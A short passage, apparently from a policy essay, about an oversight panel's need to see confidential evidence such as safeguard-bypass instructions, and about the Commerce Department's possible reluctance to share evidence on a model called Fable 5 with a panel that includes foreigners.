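A panel would need to see evidence, such as instructions for bypassing a safeguard, that the provider might want to keep secret. The Commerce Department might have been reluctant to show its evidence about Fable 5 to a panel that included foreigners.
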